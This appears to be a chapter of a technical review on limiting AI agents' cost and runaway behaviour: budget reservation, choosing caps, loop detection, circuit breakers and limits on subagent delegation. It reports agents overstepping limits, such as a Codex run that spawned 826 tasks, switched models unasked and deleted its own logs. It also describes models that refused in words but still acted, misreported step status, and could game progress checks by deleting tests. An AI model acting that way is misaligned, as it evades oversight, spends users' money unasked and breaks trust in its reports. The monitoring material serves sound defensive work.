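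Khan's version of reservation is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This brought no benefit for a single agent, since a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. The compiler's checks help only when several agents share a budget. For one agent, the important steps are making a safe estimate and checking it before the call.

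Safe estimates of a call's cost tend to be much too high. Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost and a median of 2.5 times. A version that learns from earlier calls had a median of 2.1 times. Using the provider's token counter brings the ratio close to 1 but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Because the monitor returns any reserved money that a call doesn't spend, a single agent loses the use of only the last part of its budget. In one test with a $0.05 cap, the monitor allowed 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the other 18, with 19% of the budget unspent. Parallel calls make more of the budget unavailable. If 20 calls cost $0.50 each and the monitor reserves 6.2 times as much, it holds $62 while they run.

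The guarantee also requires the provider to respect the output limit. Khan reports that the guarantee fails for models that reason in hidden text before they answer, because providers charge for hidden tokens that the output limit does not cover. Hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's separate limit on reasoning as the main control. The reservation is sound if the output limit covers both hidden and visible tokens, so an operator should check what each provider's limit includes.

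### Contracts with several limits

An agent can stay within its token budget and still make too many web searches. Ye and Tan give a formal account of limits on several resources at once. They define an agent contract as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

I and O specify the input and the required output, and S lists the tools and skills the agent may use. R sets a budget for each resource, such as tokens, calls, searches or money, and T sets a time limit. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract. A content-blind monitor can enforce R, T and the list of tools, but checking the output or its quality usually requires reading it.

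If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i used by time t and bᵢ is its budget, the contract requires cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every i. Ye and Tan measure how close an agent is to its limits by the largest fraction it has used of any budget, including time. An agent that has used 30% of its tokens, 50% of its time and 90% of its searches is at 90%. Running out of any one resource ends the contract. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own.

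Ye and Tan's monitor checks consumption after each action, and they acknowledge that a single call can exceed the budget. This seems to have happened in one of 50 trials with a team of three research agents, when an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. In all 50 trials, the budgets given to the three agents stayed within the team's total.

In another experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without one, they had six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The token cap probably did not cause this, because average use was only 7% of the cap. The agents with contracts also received prompts that stated their remaining budget. These prompts may account for much of the saving, because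 the tokens per call fell by about 80% while the number of calls only halved. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss.

In a third experiment, with 24 crisis communication tasks, token use fell by 23% with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

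The fourth experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three time limits, allowing more reasoning with each longer limit:

| Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

With the shortest limit, timeouts could account for most of the failures.

### Choosing a cap

A cap against runaway spending should be higher than the cost of nearly all legitimate runs, and that cost varies widely. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. The most expensive run of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest with the same model, but some runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30 in total tokens. An agent's own estimate is not a reliable basis for the cap, because the models' predictions were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with their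 actual use (0.39 at most).

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds that the dollar spread between repeated runs grows almost in proportion to their average cost. An allowance of $2 above the average may be generous for a $1 task and far too small for a $20 one, so it makes more sense to set the cap for each type of task as a multiple of its usual cost. Repeated runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (one geometric standard deviation). If costs followed a lognormal distribution, a cap of 1.34³ (about 2.4) times the median would stop about one legitimate run in 740. The thirtyfold differences suggest that very expensive runs are more common than this distribution predicts, so the cap would probably stop a larger share of legitimate runs.

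An operator can also set the cap from past runs without assuming how costs are distributed. If the cap equals the highest cost among n past runs and conditions have not changed, the next legitimate run will exceed it with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Keeping the false trip rate to 1% therefore requires 99 past runs, and keeping it to 0.1% requires 999.

Past costs are misleading if an earlier cap cut the runs short. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that most of its agent's failed runs ended at a cost or turn limit, so their average cost depended heavily on that limit. An operator should measure costs under a much higher limit and repeat the measurement when the model changes. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent using GPT-4 took a median of 12 turns on the tasks it solved. The four groups of runs that Kumar studied had medians between 60 and 134 turns, so a limit of 50 turns, which was generous in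 2024, would stop most of those runs.

When an agent has several limits, the tightest one causes most of the false trips. *CodeClash* (2025), a programming competition for models, limited each agent to $1 and 30 turns per round. The agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns.

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs of one coding model to calculate the effects of a tight limit. Stopping each run at the 75th percentile of turn counts would have cut costs by 13–21% but reduced the share of tasks solved by 8–16 percentage points. Much of this loss came from discarding unfinished work. If the host runtime had submitted the agent's current code at the limit, the savings would have been the same and the loss at most 4.3 points.

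Restarting a run after a monitor trips is usually a poor remedy. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examines coding runs with a total limit of 75,000 tokens, including some that a monitor stopped and restarted after 20,000 tokens. Letting the runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than any of the 56 restart rules tested. A restarted run had only 55,000 tokens left, and at least 91% of runs needed more than that to finish. When a monitor trips on a run that may be legitimate, pausing it so that a person can extend the budget is therefore better than restarting it. *EET* (2026) describes a method proposed by Gao and Peng that automatically grants one extension when an agent reaches its first limit.

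The choice of cap is a trade-off between false trips and runaway spending. Let F(B) be the share of legitimate runs that cost more than a cap B, L the average loss from a false trip, and q the share of runs that would continue until something stopped them. The expected loss per run is roughly

F(B)·L + q·B.

Suppose that a false trip costs $40 in lost work and staff time, and that one run in 500 is a runaway:

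| Cap | Legitimate runs stopped | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2% | $0.81 |
| $10 | 0.2% | $0.10 |
| $100 | 0% | $0.20 |

With these invented figures, a cap well above the usual cost is the better choice, because runaways are rare and the cap limits the damage from each one. The calculation treats runs as independent, but a faulty update could send 1,000 agents into loops at once. Together they could spend $10,000 without any of them exceeding a $10 cap, so the operator also needs a limit on total spending.

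## Detecting loops and lack of progress

A step limit or spending cap eventually ends a runaway loop, but by then the agent may have wasted the whole budget. Loop detectors are designed to stop it sooner by checking for repetition, errors or a lack of change. Useful work can have these features too, so every detector causes some false trips.

### How loops arise

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published agent code for loops that could run forever. Their examples in *When Agents Do Not Stop* show several ways such loops arise.

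Many loops begin with a retry after an error. Retrying makes sense if the cause is temporary, such as a dropped connection, but it is useless if the same input will always fail. LiteRAG, for example, asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a tool, the host runtime and the agent each make up to four attempts, one failing operation can run 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times.

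Other loops come from attempts to fix errors. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply from the model by adding the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and querying the model again. It doesn't limit the number of retries, and each one makes the conversation longer, so the next query uses more tokens.

Two agents can also get stuck in a loop by handing work back and forth. For example, a reviewer asks for changes, a writer makes them, and the reviewer finds something else to change. Neither agent looks stuck on its own, because each is responding to a new message. The previous section described this kind of loop, in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

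Finally, the model itself may control the stop condition. The open-source project Bisheng contains a loop that queries the model, adds any web search request to the history, and repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The model usually stops, but the loop has no limit on calls or time in case it doesn't.

### A null value in a ledger

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and gave it direct access to its billing databases. The agent passed a record with a corrupted null value to a formatting tool, which failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, and with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up a bill of about $50,000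 and disrupted live transactions.

These figures imply more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.33 each. That is very fast for an agent making expensive model queries one after another, so some calls probably ran in parallel. At that rate, a limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent in less than a minute, after it had spent about $670.

### Limits that miss the loop

Agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI have built-in step limits, but developers can leave them out, disable them or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

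To find such mistakes, Hou and colleagues wrote a program that analyses an agent's source code without running it. It builds a graph of the loops, model queries, tool calls and transfers between agents, then looks for cycles. It reports a cycle if the agent can reach it, each pass does something costly or adds to stored data, and no effective limit covers the repeating path.

They applied it to 6,549 Python projects. The analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. The team reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the failures, unlimited tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no turn limit for 14. The six false alarms had effective limits in places the program could not trace, such as a counter outside the loop.

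A system may have a limit that does not cover the repeating path. Suppose an evaluator keeps returning an agent's work until it is good enough, and the agent may take at most 10 turns per attempt. After 50 rejections, the agent has taken up to 500 turns without breaking its limit. The developer also needs a limit on the number of attempts, or one that counts turns across all of them.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher, because the team found seven more failures when they checked alerts from two other language-model tools on 264 of the projects. The study examined code rather than runs, so it shows that these agents could loop forever but not how often they do.

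A similar gap appeared in a running agent system described in *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). The system processes DNA data in 16 steps, using a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, and allows 200 tool calls per step by default. In one test, the team removed a file that a step needed and left no backup. The system should have passed the problem to a repair agent, but it retried the whole step five times, until the test timed out.

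### Step caps, timeouts and watchdogs

A step cap ends every loop that it covers, but it also cuts short slow jobs and stops some agents that have already finished their work. Six times in 16 runs of RADAgent, the model completed a step's output but kept making calls until it reached the step's 200-call limit.

A timeout can limit a single call or a whole run. A per-call timeout ends a command that hangs, but it doesn't detect a loop of quick calls. A whole-run timeout ends such a loop, but the damage done by then depends on how fast the agent works. At the ledger agent's average rate, a ten-minute limit would have allowed more than $8,000 of spending.

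A watchdog timer is a countdown that a working program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and restarts the computer. Engineers use watchdogs in equipment that is hard to restart by hand, such as spacecraft. A monitor for an agent could reset its timer whenever an event record arrives and trip after 15 minutes without one. This would catch an agent that is stuck because a command it ran is waiting for a password. It would not catch a looping agent, which keeps resetting the timer by constantly producing records. To catch loops, the monitor should reset the timer only when the agent makes progress, so it needs some way to measure progress.

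### Repeated calls in a sliding window

A monitor can look for repetition directly by comparing hashes of recent calls. The following rule remembers the last six calls and trips when three of them are identical:

```
WINDOW = 6      # number of recent calls to remember
LIMIT  = 3      # number of identical calls that causes a trip
recent = empty list

before each tool call:
    h = keyed_hash(tool name, arguments)
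    add h to the end of recent
    if recent holds more than WINDOW hashes:
        remove the oldest
    if h appears LIMIT times in recent:
        block the call and trip
    else:
        allow the call
```

The host runtime calculates the hash, so the monitor never receives the arguments. The table shows how the rule applies to three agents. The first alternates between running a failing command and reading the same log file. The second checks every 30 seconds whether a ten-minute build has finished. The third repeats a failing request with a new timestamp each time. The hashes are invented, and the number after each one is how often it appears in the window.

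| Call | True loop | Legitimate polling | Loop with changing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 (1) | c4 (1) | d0 (1) |
| 2 | b7 (1) | c4 (2) | 9e (1) |
| 3 | a1 (2) | c4 (3), trip | 52 (1) |
| 4 | b7 (2) | | f3 (1) |
| 5 | a1 (3), trip | | 18 (1) |
| 6 | | | 6b (1) |

The rule stops the true loop at the fifth call. A rule that required three identical calls in a row would miss it because the two calls alternate. In a loop of p different calls, the third copy of a call comes 2p calls after the first, so the window must hold at least 2p + 1 calls. A window of six catches loops of one or two calls, and a window of 20 catches loops of up to nine.

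The rule falsely trips on the polling agent after one minute. Adding a hash of the result to each entry would not help, because the result is "still running" every time. A better remedy is to give the agent a tool with its own timeout that waits for the build and returns once. Alternatively, the operator can exempt the status check from the rule and limit how often and for how long the agent may use it.

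The loop with changing arguments never trips the rule. The host runtime can remove timestamps and counters before hashing, but somebody has to list those fields for each tool. It can also hash only the results, which catches the loop if every request returns the same error message. A cruder rule uses no hashes and trips after, for example, ten consecutive failures of the same tool. This rule might have caught the ledger agent even if the agent tried a different correction each time, provided the formatting tool kept failing.

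### How often agents repeat themselves

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, measured repetition in seven models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They use the term "operational hallucination" for when an agent keeps acting although its actions no longer fit the state of the task. As an indicator of this, they counted a run as stuck if it contained three or more identical tool calls in a row.

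Each model attempted four tasks with a limit of ten turns. Two tasks presented a dilemma, such as whether to change a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child. The other two were a malicious request to delete a patient's record and an ordinary request to calculate an average profit. When the models planned briefly and then started work, 9 of the 28 runs met the definition of stuck. Five of these were on the dilemmas, three on the malicious request and one on the ordinary task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B never got stuck. Each model ran each task only once, so the results give only a rough idea of how often such repetition happens.

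"Safety drift" is a different failure, in which an agent says it will not do something and then starts doing it. On the malicious request, four of the seven models refused in words but still used their tools. The scoring counted any tool call as a violation, even one that only read the file. A content-blind monitor can record these calls but can't detect the contradiction, because the refusal exists only in the text.

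### Asking the agent to finish

A detector can respond to a loop by prompting the agent to finish instead of halting it. When RADAgent's host runtime detects repeated identical calls, it adds a prompt telling the model to stop using tools and write its final summary. Guo and colleagues report that the runtime added this prompt 14 times in six sessions, and that the prompt ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the loop continued to the 200-call limit.

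Ending the loop did not always save the task. Of the 12 steps in which the prompt ended the loop, eight succeeded and four failed. Three of those failures came from the same step, which never succeeded even though the prompt ended every loop. A reminder is enough when an agent repeats a call because it hasn't noticed that it has finished, but an agent that can't solve the problem only gives up sooner, which still saves money.

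The team also tested the mechanism with two scripted stand-ins for the model. One looped until it received the prompt and then stopped at the fourth turn. The other ignored every prompt and ran to the limit. A prompt works only if the model responds to it, so a hard limit is still necessary.

### Cycle detection

The hash window has a serious weakness with programming agents, which often alternate between editing a file and running the same tests. The rule above would trip on the third test run, which is the sixth call, even though every edit was different.

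Cycle detection avoids this by comparing whole sequences. For each length p up to some maximum, the monitor checks whether the last three consecutive blocks of p hashes are identical. The sequence A B A B A B contains the block A B three times, so the monitor trips at the sixth call. In the sequence of edits and tests, no block repeats, because each edit has a new hash. However, one different call breaks the pattern, so the monitor again misses a loop that includes a fresh timestamp.

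Even an exact cycle doesn't prove that an agent will loop forever. A deterministic program with no outside input must loop forever once it returns to an earlier state, but an agent's history contains the repeated calls, so the model receives a different input on each pass and may break out by itself. Requiring more repetitions before the monitor acts gives the agent more time to break out, but wastes more money if it doesn't.

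The same method can find cycles in the sequence of message senders. A writer and a reviewer also alternate in normal work, so limiting the number of rounds is more useful here than flagging every alternation.

### State-change checks

A monitor can also check whether an agent's actions have any effect. The host runtime can hash the agent's working folder after each call and pass the result to the monitor. If the hash has not changed after 30 calls, the agent may be stuck, or it may still be reading source files before its first edit.

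The check works better combined with the hash window. If the host runtime includes the state of the folder in the hash of each call, rerunning the same tests counts as a repeat only if the folder hasn't changed. A record of earlier states also reveals when an agent makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again, because the folder keeps returning to the same hash.

Developers must exclude files that change by themselves, such as logs and caches, from the check, or every call will seem to have an effect. The check also covers only the state that the host runtime can measure. For example, while an agent polls a build on another machine, the agent's folder stays the same.

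### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker counts consecutive failed calls to a tool or service. When the count reaches a threshold, it blocks all calls for a waiting period, then allows one trial call. If the trial succeeds, the breaker allows all calls again, and if it fails, another waiting period begins, often longer than the last.

Suppose the breaker trips after five failures and waits one minute, then doubles the wait after each failed trial. It allows trial calls about 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes after tripping, so a service that stays broken for an hour receives ten calls, however often the agent tries. If the service recovers, the agent can use it again without anyone resetting the breaker, which makes circuit breakers well suited to temporary faults. Waiting doesn't fix a permanent fault, such as a corrupted record, so the operator should also set a maximum number of trials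 before the monitor alerts a person.

After a tool call is refused, the model may use another paid query to request the same call again. The host runtime should therefore pause the agent during the waiting period or count refused calls towards its step limit. Agents that share a service should also share a breaker, or each of them will make its own five failed calls.

Yu and colleagues describe an agent that calculated the correct average profit early in its run and then recalculated it until it ran out of turns. A circuit breaker would not have helped, because it responds only to failures and every one of those repeated calls could succeed while being useless.

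### Measuring progress

A content-blind monitor can measure activity and change, but neither guarantees progress. Suppose an agent rewrites the same paragraph fifty times. Each call has new arguments, changes the file, and succeeds, so of the detectors described here, only the step cap and the timeouts can trigger. An agent that improves the paragraph with each revision could produce the same records. Hou and colleagues exclude such loops from their study because source code can't reveal them.

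The task sometimes provides a measure of progress. Programmers can prove that a loop ends by finding a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero. Few agents make such steady progress, but many tasks have a number that should fall eventually, such as the count of failing tests or unreconciled ledger entries. If the ledger agent's monitor had received the count of unreconciled entries, it could have detected that the count wasn't falling while the number of calls rose into the thousands.

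The rule has to allow for setbacks. An agent that restructures a program may begin with 12 failing tests, raise the number to 40 and then reduce it to 9. A monitor that tripped on any increase would stop it halfway. A safer monitor would record the lowest number so far and trip only if the agent has not beaten it within, for example, 50 calls. The agent must not be able to change the check, since deleting a failing test also lowers the count. The host runtime can prevent this by running a separate copy of the tests.

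RADAgent runs a check of this kind after every step. Its host runtime examines the output files and, if they are valid, ignores the status the model reported. In 16 runs with 169 step executions, the runtime corrected the reported status 15 times. In nine cases the model had reported failure although its output was valid, and the other six were the completed steps that had reached the call limit. A content-blind monitor could use the same check if it received only the check's result.

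Such checks are often shallow. RADAgent's check mainly tests whether the expected files exist, are not empty and have the right basic structure. When Guo and colleagues planted faults across the 16 steps, it caught only 39 of the 87 that applied. A comparison with stored reference results caught all 12 files that were well formed but contained wrong numbers, but this method requires knowing the right answer in advance, which people rarely do for the work they give to agents.

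Many tasks, such as writing a market analysis, have no external check. For these, an operator can ask the agent to keep a list of subtasks and count the ones it marks as complete. That count is easy to monitor, but it relies on the judgement of the model that may be stuck.

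## Limits on delegation between agents

A loop detector that checks each agent separately can miss a run in which every agent makes progress but keeps starting more agents. The cost of such a run depends mainly on the number of agents and how much text each one processes.

### Why agents start subagents

Agents delegate partly to save space in the context window. Simon Willison, a software developer, says the window usually holds at most about a million tokens, and that models often score better on benchmarks below 200,000. A subagent that returns only a summary keeps search results and test logs out of the parent's history. OpenAI says in its Codex documentation that subagents can also save time by working in parallel.

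Some legitimate tasks need a great many subagents, so a limit on delegation may have to allow hundreds or even thousands. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) gives the example of a document with 1,772 labelled entries spread over 536,000 tokens. A single coding agent tends to search such a document for text patterns without reading every entry. Lumer and Paul's agent instead writes a script that starts a subagent for each entry or group of entries and runs them all at once. With the same model, GPT-5, this raised the score on a test of long documents from 71.75% to 81.36%. Lumer and Paul did not measure exactly how many tokens this used.

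### How a tree of agents grows

Suppose an agent starts 10 subagents, each of those starts 10 more, and so on to a delegation depth of 3. The tree then contains

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents.

A fourth generation would bring the total to 11,111. About 90% of the agents are always in the last generation, so lowering the depth limit by one removes most of the tree.

Real agents vary in how many subagents they start. If the number is random, with the same mean m for every agent, the tree is what mathematicians call a branching process. The expected size of generation k is mᵏ, so the expected total is

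1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is below 1.

| Mean number of subagents per agent | Expected total number of agents |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No upper bound |

When m is close to 1, a small change in agents' behaviour has a large effect. A new model or a reworded prompt that made agents delegate 10% more often could raise m from 0.9 to 0.99 and increase the average bill tenfold.

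Tree sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of subagents per agent follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9, 41% of trees consist of the first agent alone and 56% have at most two agents. The standard deviation is about 30, three times the average size, because a few trees grow very large. A handful of test runs could easily miss these large trees. With a mean of 1.1 and no limit, about 18% of trees would never stop growing.

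A content-blind monitor can estimate m from the parent-child links in its event records. The estimate will be too low while many agents are still running, because they may start more subagents.

### 826 tasks from one prompt

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that one prompt to Codex on 10 July 2026 led to 826 child tasks and an estimated $78,000 of token use. The user had asked Codex to check the user interface of one part of a product, but the work spread to server infrastructure, login, security audits and release preparation. The agent also switched to a more capable model without asking. The user had no spending cap or alert. Cross adds that the agent deleted most of its own logs, and that the records recovered from the user's machine contained only metadata.

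These are Cross's figures, and the cost is an estimate. Cross does not name the user, and neither the user's own account nor a confirmation from OpenAI seems to be public.

The token figures also don't fit the cost well. Cross reports that 104 of the tasks logged about 147.9 billion tokens on the user's machine. Even if those tasks accounted for the whole $78,000, the price would be only $0.53 per million tokens. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a larger bill from the same year, for 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or $2.16 per million. At that price, the 104 tasks alone would have cost about $320,000. The local counters may have counted the same text several times, or an unusually large share of the tokens may have come from the provider's cache.

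The larger bill came from about 100 Codex instances that a team of three intentionally ran to review code, look for security flaws and sort bug reports for an open-source project. A monitor that compared only the totals would have rated this legitimate fleet as a greater risk than the runaway one.

If Cross's estimate is right, the child tasks cost about $94 each. A cap of $100 per agent would not have stopped a task of average cost, and would have allowed up to $82,600 in total. A limit of 50 child tasks would have stopped the run after about $4,700, assuming the first 50 cost the average amount.

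A fault in the host runtime can also multiply tasks. In June 2026, Codex users found their usage allowances draining abnormally fast, in some cases after a single message. *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that OpenAI traced this to several faults acting together. One fault in splitting up tasks created extra subtasks, and another triggered automatic code reviews too often. Some of the usage also appeared under the wrong model in users' statistics. Prompting the model to delegate less would not have fixed these faults, and a monitor that relied on the same statistics would have received false numbers.

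### What each limit leaves open

An operator can limit the depth of the tree, the fan-out of each agent, the number of agents running at once, the total number started, or the money they spend. Each limit leaves some way for the cost to grow:

| Limit | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3 generations of subagents | 1,111 agents at a fan-out of 10, and more at a higher one |
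| Fan-out | 10 subagents per agent | A tree that never stops growing |
| Concurrency | 20 agents at a time | 2,880 ten-minute agents in a day |
| Total number | 100 agents per task | A few very expensive agents |
| Budget per agent | $100 each | $82,600 across 826 agents |
| Shared budget | $100 for the whole tree | One branch that uses up the money the others need |

Limits on depth and fan-out work best together, since the two numbers determine the largest possible tree of agents. The fan-out limit must cover an agent's whole lifetime, because a limit of 10 per turn would let an agent that takes 50 turns start 500 subagents.

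A concurrency limit caps how fast a tree of agents can spend money. If the limit is 20 agents and each spends $1 a minute, the tree can spend at most $600 in the half hour after an alert, before someone responds. But the limit can also halt legitimate work. If 20 agents are running and each is waiting for a new subagent to finish, none of the subagents can start. The host runtime can prevent this by refusing the new subagents, so that the parents do the work themselves, or by not counting waiting agents toward the limit.

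A limit on the total number of agents does not limit how many tokens each one uses. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, compares two users' runs on similar machines. One run had 360 subagents and the other 352, but the first used 2.6 times as many tokens. The poster attributes this to the 360 subagents each receiving the history of a long conversation, while the 352 belonged to a new session. Another user examined Codex's source code and found that subagents inherit the retained conversation by default, but not the parent's reasoning or tool calls. If a parent has a history of 200,000 tokens, 360 subagents with copies of it process 72 million tokens in their first queries alone.

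Long-lived agents can use even more tokens. rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a single prompt to Claude Code that ran for 23 hours. Of those tokens, 22 long-lived "teammates" used 2.34 billion, or about 106 million each. A limit of 100 agents would have allowed all 22. These are individual users' accounts, but they are consistent with the earlier arithmetic on long runs.

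A shared budget is the only one of these limits that directly caps what the whole tree can spend. It does not limit how fast the agents work, so a thousand of them could still overload a database without spending much money. An operator who wants to prevent both overspending and overload also needs a concurrency limit.

All these limits depend on the monitor's records of which agent started which. In Lumer and Paul's system, an agent can start subagents with ordinary tool calls, which the model's provider limits per turn, or by running a script through the shell, which avoids that limit and can start thousands. Their system still enforces a depth limit, 3 by default, but a host runtime that treated each scripted agent as a new user session would record it at depth zero with a new budget.

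A gateway can close this gap, because every subagent must query a model. The host runtime gives each tree its own access key. The gateway counts each query toward the tree whose key it carries and refuses queries without a key. The operator must also block direct connections to the provider. Operating-system process limits add a further barrier on the agent's own machine.

### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

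As of September 2026, Codex had subagents enabled by default. One setting limits how many subagent threads can be open at once in a session, excluding the main thread. If the user leaves it blank, Codex chooses a value, which OpenAI's page on subagents does not give. The examples on that page use 6 and 8. The page lists no setting for delegation depth or the total number of agents.

Codex starts subagents when the user asks for them or when a project's instruction files call for them. At the highest intelligence level, Ultra, ChatGPT can also delegate without a request. In June, OpenAI was still telling users that Codex started subagents only when they explicitly asked. A user who relied on that statement could later have had Codex start subagents because of a line in a project file.

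Codex can also limit the total tokens used by all the agent threads in a session. It periodically reminds the agents how many tokens remain and aborts their turns when the budget runs out (Vaughan, 2026, *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*). Vaughan calls this the first built-in cost control in Codex CLI to cover a whole agent tree. An earlier setting limited only the text in a single model call, so it could not cap the agents' combined token use. If the new budget counts tokens only after each call, parallel agents can still exceed it.

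Soldani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that Claude Code can run up to a thousand copies in a single run. Soldani checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026. A ceiling of a thousand would stop endless growth but hardly limit cost, because a thousand agents would spend about $94,000 at the average in Cross's report.

### Dividing a budget without copying it

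The simplest way to apply one budget to a whole tree is to divide it at every delegation. A parent with $100 might keep $20 and give $20 to each of four subagents. If an agent holds a balance B, keeps s for itself and gives b₁, b₂, …, bₙ to its subagents, the monitor requires

s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

Each division leaves the total unchanged or reduces it, so the tree can never hold more than the original $100, however deep it grows. The agent contracts described earlier follow the same rule. A host runtime that copied the parent's $100 limit to every subagent would let four subagents spend $400 in total.

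Dividing the budget also makes deep trees hard to sustain. If each agent splits its whole budget equally among 10 subagents, the balance per agent falls from $100 to $10, then $1, then $0.10. If the monitor charges a non-refundable $0.50 to start each subagent, $100 pays for at most 200 of them, even if they do almost nothing.

The drawback is that a parent has to guess how much each subagent will need, so one may run out while another has $15 to spare. The monitor can return unspent money to the parent, but only after the subagent and all its descendants have finished. Otherwise, they could spend money that the parent has already given to another agent.

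Alternatively, all the agents can draw on one shared balance. This avoids the guessing but allows the race mentioned earlier, in which several agents spend the same money at once. In an example from Sterling (2026), *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, one agent spends $45,000 of a $100,000 budget while another spends $60,000.

The fault can hide in three lines of code that look correct:

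```
if spent + estimate <= cap:
    cost = await query_model()    # other agents run during this wait
    spent = spent + cost
```

While the first agent waits for the model, the others pass the same check against the old total, even in a single-threaded program. Reserving each query's cost before sending it prevents this. If the agents run in separate threads, the check and the reservation also need a lock so that only one agent can perform them at a time. Agents on different machines need a shared database that provides the same guarantee.

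Khan tested what happens when a programmer forgets this precaution. A version without synchronisation, written with Python's asyncio library, exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the shared budget correctly, including a Python counter with a lock, each ran 30 times without exceeding it. Khan describes the result as deterministic, so it shows that the fault is real and that ordinary code can prevent it, but it does not show how often the fault would occur in normal use. Khan assigns 11 of the reports in the overrun catalogue to this mechanism.

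The compiler checks in Khan's Rust version do help here, because they reject the faulty code before it can run. In 60 further runs with delegation, the agents never exceeded the total budget or any of the 180 subagent budgets. But none of the projects Khan surveyed is written in Rust, so a lock is the practical solution for their developers.

In Sterling's solution, agents can only propose changes. A central component with access to the full balance checks each proposal, rejects any that would break a rule, and records each decision in a log that nobody can edit. Sterling calls this component a "meta-agent", but it decides by running a fixed checklist in ordinary code. In the example, it would approve whichever purchase came first and refuse the other.

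### Requiring each delegation to shrink the task

An agent can also delegate its entire task to a subagent, which delegates it to another, and so on, without any of them doing the work. A fan-out limit does not stop such a chain because each agent starts only one subagent.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe a rule in their coding agent, Volt, meant to stop subagents from delegating all their work. When a subagent wants to start another, it must declare which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will keep. If it can't name anything it will keep, the host runtime rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work directly. The rule does not apply to the first agent or to read-only explorers, which can't start subagents. It also exempts agents that split their work among parallel subagents, so it does not limit fan-out.

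Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each delegation must reduce the caller's responsibility, so the chain has to end and needs no depth limit. This follows only if the reductions are real and can't continue forever. An agent could declare that it is keeping "checking the result" and hand over everything else, and its subagent could do the same. Both declarations would satisfy the rule, even though the task had hardly shrunk.

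The evidence for the rule is limited. Ehrlich and Blackman observed no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but it tested reasoning over long documents and was not designed to provoke it. They also do not report a comparison without the rule. Volt has another tool that starts a subagent for every item in a list, and those subagents can use the tool themselves. This did not lead to endless recursion either, probably because each level worked on smaller units, such as the files within one repository, according to Ehrlich and Blackman.

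A content-blind monitor can check that the declaration exists but can't judge whether it is sensible. It can enforce a numerical version for tasks that consist of a list. The host runtime could give every subagent a shorter list than its parent's, never put the same item on two siblings' lists, and forbid an agent with only one item from delegating. A list of n items could then produce at most 2n − 1 agents, with n agents holding one item each and n − 1 splitting the lists. For the 1,772 entries in Lumer and Paul's example, the limit would be 3,543 agents. Tasks such as "find out why the server is slow" have no such list, so they still need a depth limit or a budget.

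### A shared budget for harm

Most of the limits above treat a subagent that reads files the same as one that can delete a database. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes limiting the second kind much more strictly. Subagents start in a sandbox, where searching, reasoning and starting other subagents use up only computing power. When a subagent asks for permission to do something irreversible, such as deploying code, the monitor counts the request against a budget shared by the whole tree of agents. The budget is measured in probability of a catastrophe, which the operator defines in advance.

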